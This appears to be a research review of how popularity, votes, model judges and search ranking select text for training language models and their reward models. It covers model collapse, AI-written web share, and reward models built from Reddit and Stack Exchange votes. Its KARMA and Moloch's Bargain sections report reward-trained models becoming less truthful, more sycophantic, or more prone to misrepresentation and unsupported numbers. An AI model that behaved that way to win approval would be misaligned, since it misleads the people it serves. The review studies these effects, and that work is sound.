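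The data for a better test already exist. *twitter100m_tweets* contains 88 million tweets, with the author, the date and separate counts of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. It has no view counts, so researchers could not match exposure exactly, but they could get closer by comparing tweets from the same author in the same month. The experiment would go like this:

1. Select tweets with similar interaction totals, for example between 500 and 1,000.
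2. Pair tweets that match on author, month, length and topic, since the ratio of likes to retweets varies with the subject.
3. Put the tweet with more likes per retweet from each pair in one set and its partner in another.
4. Train several copies of the same model on each set, and several more on randomly chosen tweets of the same length and topic.

If both popular sets did the same damage compared with random tweets, there would be little reason to prefer likes to retweets when choosing training text. If the set with fewer likes per retweet did more damage, a low ratio of likes to retweets would be a useful warning sign. There should be enough tweets for both sets. If 2.84% of the whole dataset has more than 500 interactions, as in the team's sample, about 2.5 million tweets qualify, and a set of 1.2 million tokens needs only about 40,000 tweets of 30 tokens each.

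Testing endorsement would take more work, because people would have to say which tweets they wanted to see more of. Two sets of 40,000 tweets would need at least 80,000 ratings, even with one rating per tweet. That is about five times as many as Milli and colleagues collected in their audit of Twitter's feed. Science questions would also be too narrow a test of the resulting models, so people would need to compare the models' answers and say, after some thought, which they valued more.

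## Which synthetic text returns to training data

People wrote most of the tweets and web pages discussed so far. Since late 2022, language models have written a growing share of the web, and some of that text becomes training data for later models. A model writes something, people or programs decide whether to publish, copy or keep it, and a developer trains the next model on what remains. A preference too weak to matter in one round of this loop can build up over several.

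The image generator Midjourney produces four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney images, contains only the ones that users enlarged. Chatbot users make a similar selection when they ask for several drafts and post only the one they like.

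### Model collapse

Training on model output can cause problems even if nobody selects which output to use. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output can lose the rarer parts of the original data. Researchers call this model collapse.

Chance alone can remove a rare subject from training data. Suppose a developer trains each new model on 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote, and on average one document in 1,000 is about beekeeping. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 documents is about beekeeping, in which case the next model can't learn the subject from them. Common subjects last much longer. If each model reproduces the proportions in its training data, the chance that two randomly chosen documents are about different subjects falls by an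 average of only 0.1% per round of training, so it takes about 690 rounds to halve. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) also found that forgetting takes a long time in simple cases with many samples.

The developer in this example throws away the old documents each round, which real developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models can avoid collapse if developers keep the original data and add each round's synthetic data to it.

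A simple case shows why. Suppose each model has to learn a single number, such as the average length of a sentence, and each new batch of text adds a random error with variance v. If every batch replaces the last one, the errors pile up, and the variance after 100 rounds is 100v. If the developer keeps all the batches, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the data and shifts the estimate by only 1/k of its own error. The variance after k rounds is then

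v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds π²/6 × v, or about 1.64v. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend this result to many other statistical models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this by finding that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Both results can be right. In the sentence-length example, the error stays below 1.64v however many synthetic batches the developer adds, so the model doesn't break down. But 100 batches of human text would have cut the error to 0.01v, while 99 synthetic batches don't reduce it at all. Some researchers count this failure to improve as collapse and others don't. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) objects to treating it as the same outcome as a breakdown.

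Accumulation doesn't always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but also constructs artificial cases in which the model collapses arbitrarily fast. A complete breakdown still looks unlikely, because developers can keep their old crawls and many old pages stay online. The bigger gap in this research is that it mostly treats synthetic data as a random sample of what models write, even though people and programs choose what to keep.

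### How selection builds up

Ferbach and colleagues add that choice to the loop. In each round, the current model writes K candidates and a person picks one. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. This is the Bradley–Terry formula extended from two options to K. The next model then learns to write what people picked. When K is large,

new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) ÷ (average of e^r over the old model's outputs).

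Each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, where r measures how strongly the output is preferred, then divides by the average e^r so that the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with above-average e^r become more common. After t rounds, an output's original probability has been multiplied by e^(t × r) before the division, so ten rounds of a weak preference have the same effect as five rounds of one twice as strong.

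Ferbach and colleagues also show that t rounds of this loop give the same result as training with the score as a reward and a penalty of strength 1/t for diverging from the first model. A developer who trains on what people chose to post is therefore optimising for their choices, even without building a reward model or seeing the drafts they rejected.

For this result, Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone chooses by the same fixed score, that each model learns the distribution of chosen outputs perfectly, and that no human text enters after the first round. For the long-run results, they also assume that the score has a maximum and that the first model sometimes gets close to it. The loop then converges on the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could write, so it can make a rare kind of text common but can't produce new kinds.

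In the made-up example below, 60% of the first model's posts are calm explanations, 30% are jokes and 10% are angry. If people choose what to share, explanations score 0, jokes 0.5 and angry posts 1. If they choose what they approve of, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. In the last two rows, half of each round's training text is human writing in the original proportions.

| | Explanations | Jokes | Angry posts |
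|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Five rounds of sharing | 3% | 19% | 78% |
| Five rounds of approval | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Five rounds of sharing, half human text | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| Five rounds of approval, half human text | 71% | 23% | 6% |

The same first model ends up writing mostly angry posts if its training posts are selected by sharing, and almost none if they are selected by approval. One round of selection by sharing raises angry posts only from 10% to 20%, which a developer might attribute to a change in the news. Selection by approval also nearly eliminates jokes, even though people in this example like them reasonably well.

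If people choose between only two drafts each time, five rounds of sharing raise angry posts to about 37% instead of 78%. When people choose among K drafts, no output can become more than K times as common in a single round.

### What mixing in human text changes

If half the training text is always human writing, every kind of text keeps at least half its original share. This limits the drift but doesn't undo it. In the example, selection by sharing settles at about 27% angry posts, however long the loop runs.

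Ferbach and colleagues prove similar results for the general case. The average value of e^r still rises above its starting level, and the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data as long as selected text makes up less than 1/K of each round's training data, or a quarter for a choice among four images. Larger shares can be stable, as the example shows, but the proof doesn't cover them.

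The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500 to train the next model. When they scored images by how much they looked like planes, the model ended up producing almost only planes. They then scored images by how confident a classifier was about what each one showed. This score was not designed to favour any class, but the classes still became more and more unequal, probably because some were easier for the classifier to recognise. When two-thirds of the training images were real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose.

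Human data protects less well against people who manipulate the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not stop manipulated choices from misdirecting the model. People's preferences also change over time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change along with the model and finds that this alters where the loop settles. If readers get used to machine prose and start to prefer it, an early bias could strengthen itself.

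### How text changes when models retell it

Models also change text when they rewrite it, before anybody chooses between versions. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using 1,800 chains. In each chain, a model rewrote a human text and passed the result to a fresh copy of itself, for 50 steps. The researchers used six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, and told each one to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

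They then fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original:

final value = a + b × initial value.

If b is between −1 and 1, further retelling brings every text closer to a/(1 − b), which they call an attractor. Suppose the property is the years of education needed to understand a text, with a = 8 and b = 0.2. A text that starts at 5 years ends at 9, and one that starts at 20 ends at 12. Further retelling would bring both closer to 10.

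Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property they tested. Rude or disrespectful language quickly fell to almost nothing. Open-ended instructions such as "continue this text" changed texts more than strict ones such as "rephrase this text". Some models made texts longer and others made them shorter. The result of a single rewrite often didn't predict the result at the end of the chain. For example, when models took inspiration from a text, Mistral's version was less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine.

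According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural transmission, people retelling stories pass on negative information more readily than positive information and favour details that fit stereotypes. Language models asked to summarise the same stories show many of these biases. This is compatible with the drop in toxicity, because a model can describe a plane crash without toxic language. When models retell text, they may therefore remove the insults that help political tweets spread but keep the bad news.

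*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that repeated translation by models also distorts information, especially in longer chains, and that tighter instructions and less randomness reduce the distortion. This differs from model collapse because nobody retrains the models in these chains. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated rewriting by a fixed model may even increase sentence variety.

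### Models as judges and search rankers

Programs increasingly make these choices too. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose. On average, the models chose the machine-written version more often than people did.

The gap between models' and people's preferences was largest for products. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a re-analysis of the same data, reports that models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, GPT-4's text is 1.2 to 2.9 points above human text when a model chooses and about 0.6 below it when a person does. The next round of training would therefore be pushed in opposite directions depending on whether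 models or people selected the text.

The models may have chosen GPT-4's scientific abstracts because they were better written. In the 2024 version of *AI-AI Bias*, human judges preferred them too, choosing them 60% of the time, compared with 52–82% for the models. The human figure comes from a small group of research assistants, and the models tested are now old, so their percentages are only a rough guide to how current models choose.

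Żatuchin found no clear evidence that models favour their own writing, using data from Laurito and colleagues in which the same five models were both writers and judges. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general patterns predicted, a difference small enough to be chance. The analysis would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. This matters for the loop because filters that each favoured a different model's prose would partly cancel out, whereas a shared preference pushes every developer's data in the same direction.

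Żatuchin cites research suggesting that model judges have this preference because they give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If so, using models as judges would make model collapse worse, because the judges would filter out unusual text in addition to what is lost by chance.

Search engines can have a similar bias. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes earlier findings that neural search systems, which use a trained network to judge relevance, rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Keyword-matching systems don't consistently favor either. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the neural systems' bias to their training examples, in which superficial features happen to correlate with relevance.

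Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* that when 67% of the pages in their experimental collection were AI-written, AI text made up more than 80% of what the search system showed. The ratio of AI to human text therefore rose from about 2:1 to at least 4:1 in a single step. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the shift.

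### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used two AI detectors to analyse 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl in all languages. It corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used one of the same detectors on English pages. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites by testing 15 pages from each. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only newly published English articles. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results.

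| Source | What it counted | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | More than a third |
| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly AI text, January–July 2026 | At least 21% |
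| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The figures of 33% and 10% both describe English pages in the summer of 2026. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues included text that a person wrote and a model edited, and adjusted for AI text the detectors missed. Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages the detector flagged as showing significant signs of AI writing. Their figure for newer pages is less certain, because Pew Research Center found publication dates on only about 10–15% of pages.

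Detectors are also falling behind. He and Govindan generated test sites with newer models and found that their method missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector caught every new test page they gave it from one website builder, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000.

Graphite reports that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The AI share of all pages can still rise as new pages are added or replace old ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

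AI text is least common on the sites that attract the most important links, appearing on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked group of domains and 27.5% in the least-linked group. Common Crawl visits well-linked sites more thoroughly, which probably keeps out some machine text. That protection may not last. He and Govindan found 32 near-identical AI-written sites that carried no advertisements but linked to sites in a network whose members pay for links to improve their search rankings.

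Ordinary quality filters may not help much either. Before looking for AI text, He and Govindan removed pages that failed the hand-written rules of Dolma, an open training dataset. Their 21% figure therefore covers sites with plenty of text that a developer using those rules would have kept.

Money seems to influence what gets published. Among the sites that He and Govindan sampled from Common Crawl, 80% of the mostly AI-written ones had a clear financial incentive, compared with 60% of the others. The AI-written sites were also less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%), which suggests that their owners earn more from single visits than from loyal readers. One advertising account was linked to 18 such sites with more than 290,000 posts, all under invented authors' names. An owner like this keeps publishing whatever attracts clicks, whether or not readers like it.

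### How much of it gets found

Text that nobody finds is unlikely to attract links or copies. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that in June 2025, 14% of the articles in Google's results and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were AI-written. Because about half of new articles are AI-written, Graphite concludes that AI articles perform badly. That comparison is biased against AI articles, because search results also include articles from before ChatGPT existed. Graphite's ranking data are better evidence of poor performance. Only 7% of the articles in first place were AI-written, half the share across all positions.

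Bing showed less of a difference. The researchers He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches in 2025 and found a mostly AI-written site in the top ten results for 44% of them. The median rank of these sites was 12, compared with 11 for other sites. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the sources the chatbots cited were AI-written.

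These results do not show the strong preference for machine text found in the laboratory. Commercial search engines probably also use links and a site's reputation, which favour older human sites. On this evidence, search slightly slows the spread of AI text or leaves it alone. But 14–18% is a large share of what people see, and developers may later collect the pages that those people write, link to or copy.

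### Checking text before reusing it

The main reply to these worries is that developers can check synthetic text instead of selecting it by popularity. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews several methods, such as using a separate model to select only good samples and correcting samples with expert rules before reusing them. Checks are most reliable for code, mathematical proofs and similar text that a program can test.

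An imperfect verifier can still work well. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each round triples the ratio of correct to wrong answers, so the correct share rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. The improvement depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. If the verifier shares a misconception with the model and accepts the wrong answer as often as the right one, that ratio is 1 and repeating the process doesn't help.

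*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines checking synthetic data with accumulating it. In each round, the developer generates a large pool of instructions, selects a small part of it and has a strong labeller supply verified answers. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the same base model on all the verified data so far. Restarting from the base model prevents one round's errors from reaching the next through the model, though they can still do so through the data.

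No program can test advice or humour, so a developer can use another model to judge which text to keep, but model judges may prefer prose written by models. The developer can also use votes or users' reactions, but that again selects text by its popularity.

### Loss of variety

A check that only separates right from wrong gives every correct answer the same score. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, answers with equal scores keep their relative proportions, so ten different correct proofs would all survive. A score that also rewards confidence, a familiar style or a particular length gradually removes correct answers that score lower. Even with equal scores, a small sample can lose rare answers by chance.

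Narrow standards are a particular risk for organisations with little data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studies groups that judge synthetic data against their own small collections. The selected data don't reflect the variety of the wider world, and repeated training on them steadily reduces the diversity of the model's output. For instance, a hospital that kept only synthetic records resembling those of its own patients could lose records of conditions it rarely sees.

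Bestvater and colleagues found that, among web pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled, though they were still rare. More AI text on the web would have this effect even if no developer ever trained on it, so the change isn't evidence that the training loop has reduced variety. To test the loop, researchers would need to train a series of models on successive crawls and compare them with models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen AI text.

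## Public votes and audience reactions as rewards

When people choose which model outputs to post, their choices act as a hidden reward for the next model. Developers can also use public reactions as an explicit reward, usually by training a reward model to predict which of two texts got more votes. These votes are mostly on answers and comments, whereas the karma threshold used for GPT-2 selected web pages.

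### From vote totals to a score

Suppose that a question on a cooking forum has one answer with 40 votes and another with 12. The developer marks the first as preferred. The reward model reads the question with each answer in turn and gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

The loss for a pair is −log of the probability that the formula gives to the actual winner, or log(1 + e^(r_loser − r_winner)). It is 0.13 if the winner leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the winner trails by two points. Training reduces the average loss, so the pairs that the model gets wrong change the model the most. When voters disagree, the best gap between scores depends on how the votes split. If short answers beat long ones in 70% of otherwise similar pairs, the loss is lowest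 when short answers lead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.

When two answers to the same question are compared, only the difference between their scores matters, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. Answers on a busy forum get more votes than answers on a quiet one, but this doesn't change which of the two scores higher. Comparing pairs therefore removes much of the exposure problem, though an answer posted hours before the other still has an advantage.

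The basic method also ignores the margin of victory, so 40 votes against 12 counts the same as 13 against 12. *VPO* (2024) instead uses the two vote totals to set a target probability for each pair. It is unclear how much using the margin helps. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on pairs with margins of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes, and found similar results on several outside tests.

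### Forum votes as practice data

Anthropic was an early user of this method. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues prepared 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million pairs of comments from selected Reddit forums. They added 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, in which the better text was the version an editor had restored after suspected vandalism.

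Each Stack Exchange answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Only answers with different scores were paired. An answer with 2 upvotes therefore beat one with 1, but answers with 130 and 100 upvotes tied. Acceptance counted about as much as doubling the upvotes, which seems sensible because the asker often knows whether the answer solved their problem. For Reddit, the comment with more upvotes won. Neither rule adjusted for when people posted.

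Askell and colleagues used the resulting scores for a first stage of training their reward models, not as a final reward. They then trained the models on a much smaller set of comparisons for the task they cared about, such as summarising articles. Training on the forum data first made the models learn faster from the small set, even when the two datasets had little in common.

Using the votes only to label answers as good or bad worked better than using them to teach the model that one answer should outscore another. The team split each pair into two separate examples, one with each label. After further training on 500 pairs from the target task, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. After 5,000 pairs, the lead was about 2 points.

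The researchers suspected that a model trained on a forum's ranking has to unlearn parts of it later. They tested this with 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. They trained models on scrambled versions of the order before training them on the correct one. Training first on a lightly scrambled order helped, but training first on a badly scrambled one was worse than skipping this step. So a ranking by votes can be useful even if it differs from what the developer wants, as long as the two are close enough and the developer has other data to correct it. A developer who uses votes as the final reward skips that correction.

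### Correcting for a head start

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, last updated in 2023, contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums where people ask for help or information, on subjects from baking to law. To correct for posting time, it includes a pair only if the later comment had the higher score.

A comment's vote count is its number of readers times the rate at which they vote for it. If the later comment had fewer readers but still got more votes, its readers must have voted for it at a higher rate. For example, suppose that 1,000 people see a comment posted at 9 a.m. and give it 40 net votes, while 600 see one posted at noon and give it 45. The rates are 4% and 7.5%, so the noon comment has both more votes and a higher rate. If the noon comment had got 30 votes instead, its rate of 5% would still be higher, but nobody could tell this from the vote totals,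 so the rule leaves such pairs out.

(One of the selection rules in the dataset's documentation puts the two comments in the opposite order. This appears to be a slip, because the explanation and the data's time field both follow the later-comment rule.)

The correction assumes that later comments have smaller audiences, which isn't always true. Reddit can show high-scoring comments first, so a late comment that gets a few quick votes may end up with more readers than an older one, as well as more votes. Scores are also public, and the dataset's creators cite research in which a high score made further upvotes more likely. They warn that voters who couldn't see the score might have chosen differently, and that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual, since most comments cite no sources.

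A reward model trained on all 18 forums predicted the winner in 72–73% of new pairs. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% depending on the forum, and the creators expected a model trained on one forum to do poorly on an unrelated one. Applying such a model to chatbot conversations also moves it to a new setting.

Researchers still use these data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on them, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses comments from one of the forums, "Explain Like I'm Five", along with scored answers from Stack Exchange.

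### Comments that get upvotes and comments that get replies

People can vote on a comment or reply to it, and these reactions favour different comments. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained the DialogRPT models at Microsoft. One predicted a Reddit comment's upvotes minus downvotes, another the number of direct replies, and a third the length of the longest chain of replies below it. The three models learned from about 88 million pairs of comments in total, from 2011 and 2012.

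The team compared only comments that answered the same text, appeared within an hour of each other, and had counts that differed by a minimum amount. Unlike the Stanford rule, this rule keeps pairs in which the earlier comment had the higher count, so earlier comments still have some advantage, particularly in threads where most of the reading happens in the first hour.

The number of replies and the depth of the conversation had a rank correlation of 0.86. Upvotes had a correlation of only 0.35 with replies and 0.33 with depth. Even these figures may overstate how far the reactions agree, because a comment with more readers tends to get more upvotes, more replies and a deeper conversation. The next table shows how often each model picked the winner of a pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

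| Model trained on | Tested on replies | Tested on depth | Tested on upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 76.4% | 69.3% | 60.1% |
| Depth | 74.9% | 70.1% | 58.8% |
| Upvotes | 65.9% | 60.2% | 68.3% |

In one of the team's examples, the models scored several possible responses to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text). "Can you tell me how it works?" scored 0.70 for depth but 0.35 for upvotes, while a response offering a free textbook scored 0.41 for depth and 0.61 for upvotes. People answer questions and upvote useful links. A chatbot trained to get replies would probably learn to ask more questions, whether or not its users wanted them.

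Gao, Zhang and colleagues showed judges 1,000 pairs of machine-written responses and asked which response in each pair they would rather send or receive. The combination of the three scores that best predicted the judges' choices gave upvotes a weight of 1.0, depth 0.48 and direct replies −0.50.

Replies and depth are so closely related that their separate weights are hard to interpret, since a small change in the data could move weight from one to the other. The weights are therefore weak evidence that people dislike responses that attract replies. The researchers also report that preference correlated best with upvotes, but the difference was negligible. When they combined each score with a measure of how human the response sounded, the correlations were 0.470 for upvotes, 0.467 for depth and 0.465 for replies. Sounding human mattered far more, as the best combination of all three scores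 predicted 63% of choices without that measure and 79% with it.

### Which site's votes to use

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, compared votes from three sites by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The first column shows how often the model agreed with people who compared two chatbots' answers on Chatbot Arena, a public website. The second shows how often it preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one on tests in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The third shows its average score on RM-Bench, a test that includes spotting factual errors. Guessing would give about 50% in each column.

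| Source of votes | Arena users' choices | Correct answers | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 72.5% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 60.7% |

Reddit votes were barely better than chance at predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. Stack Exchange votes were the best predictors in every comparison, and votes from its mathematics site alone did about as well as votes from the whole network. The researchers credit Stack Exchange's strict moderation for its small number of very short answers. Its voters may also be better judges, since many of them can run code or follow a proof. The results don't separate these causes.

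The team then trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models became steadily better at rejecting answers with deliberate errors and answers that were well written but irrelevant. The largest model also improved at recognising correct answers in every subject tested. None of the models became better at predicting people's subjective preferences. The researchers think this is partly because many raters like long, heavily formatted answers, while the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on.

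The models did start out strongly biased toward longer answers. Early in training, they picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. With more data, the 57% figure rose slowly while the 82% figure stayed about the same. A reward model trained on only a few hundred thousand votes may therefore have learned little more than that longer answers tend to win.

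Like Anthropic, Alibaba trained its reward models on votes before training them on paid comparisons. This helped most when there were few paid comparisons. With about 7,000 comparisons, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of misleading answers from 78.9% to 86.6%, and with about 800,000, from 83.4% to 85.7%. These results are good evidence that votes can teach a reward model to notice mistakes, at least when the votes come from a site where voters care about mistakes.

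### KARMA: Reddit scores as the whole reward

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, went further and used a model of Reddit scores as the reward itself. They wanted language models to "read the room", or to know when a joke, sympathy or a blunt answer is appropriate. Their data came from about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts in 14,000 Reddit communities.

Scott and Roberts labelled each comment on its own instead of comparing pairs. A comment counted as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's score. The threshold was meant to adjust for the size of the community, but it also depends on how popular the parent comment was. A reply with 4 points under a parent with 10 counts as rewarding, while a reply with 300 points under a parent with 1,000 does not. Because a Reddit comment starts with one point, even a reply that nobody voted on passes if its parent has only 1 or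 2 points. The filters they describe include no minimum score to exclude such replies.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to predict this label from the post, the parent comment and other replies. It predicted the label correctly for about 71% of new comments. Scott and Roberts then used its predicted probability as the reward for six other models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model in two ways, either on ordinary chatbot conversations, where Reddit data entered the training only through the reward, or on Reddit conversations.

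They tested humour with a benchmark for recognising jokes, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | Humour: before | Humour: chat | Humour: Reddit | TruthfulQA: before | TruthfulQA: chat | TruthfulQA: Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
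| Falcon 7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Humour recognition scores rose for every model, but by at most 0.029. The scores are probably the share of correct answers on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of jokes and non-jokes. If so, all the models were close to guessing both before and after training, and the gains are weak evidence that they had learned to judge how an audience will react.

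Truthfulness fell more consistently. All six models got worse when they trained on ordinary chat, so exposure to Reddit's text can't be the reason. Scott and Roberts infer that the reward itself favours well-received comments over accurate ones. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, also fell for all six, but by no more than 0.03, which suggests that the models hadn't simply forgotten what they knew.

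Their inference is plausible, but the experiment had no control in which the same models were trained on the same chats with a different reward, such as one based on paid ratings or random numbers. Some or all of the fall could therefore come from this kind of training in general. The size of the fall is also hard to judge because the scale of the TruthfulQA scores is unclear.

The three Pythia models improved on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit conversations. This doesn't match the paper's abstract, which says that factuality fell in every condition. But I wouldn't take the improvement as strong evidence of honesty, because two of the models ended with almost identical scores (−5.435 and −5.436) even though one is about 14 times the size of the other.

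 This looks more like two small models falling into the same habit than two models learning to tell the truth.

The reward also had some good effects. After training on ordinary chat, five of the six models produced less toxic text and were less sycophantic. Llama was the exception, perhaps because the reward model was itself a Llama model. Training on Reddit conversations increased toxicity in the Falcon and Llama models and reduced it in the Pythia models.

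### A better predictor of karma can be a worse reward

Scott and Roberts trained a second reward model that also took a comment's community and posting time as input. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 0.752, up from 0.717 for the first. They used the second reward model to train the two models with 1 billion parameters.

Falcon did worse on all four reported measures than it had with the simpler reward model. Its toxicity score was 0.100, compared with 0.041 under the simpler reward and 0.058 before any training. Its sycophancy score was 0.593, compared with 0.383 and 0.482 respectively. Pythia was slightly worse at recognising humour and more biased, but less toxic and sycophantic. Two small models are too few to establish a general rule.

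The Falcon result has a simple explanation. A comment's community and posting time are good indicators of how many people saw it, so they help predict its score without measuring its quality. A reward model that relies on them is likely to learn less from the text, but an ordinary chatbot conversation has no community or posting time, so the model has to score the answer from the text alone. Scott and Roberts give a similar explanation and conclude that accuracy on Reddit data is a poor way to choose a reward model.

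A developer could still use information about exposure by building the reward model in two parts, one that predicts the effect of community and time and another that scores the text. The developer would train both parts together and then use only the text score as the reward. KARMA didn't test this design.

### Moloch's Bargain: training to win an audience

Votes on old comments can't show how an audience would react to new text. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) included a simulated audience in the training process. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

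Each round of the process went as follows:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.
3. The researchers kept the message that the majority chose and trained the model to write messages like it.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. This version won slightly more often on average. The researchers used 1,024 items for training in each task and another 1,024 for testing.

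GPT-4o then checked the test messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows results for the text-feedback version. "Wins" is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and problem | Qwen: wins | Qwen: messages flagged | Llama: wins | Llama: messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
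| Elections: unsupported numbers | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: unsupported numbers | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

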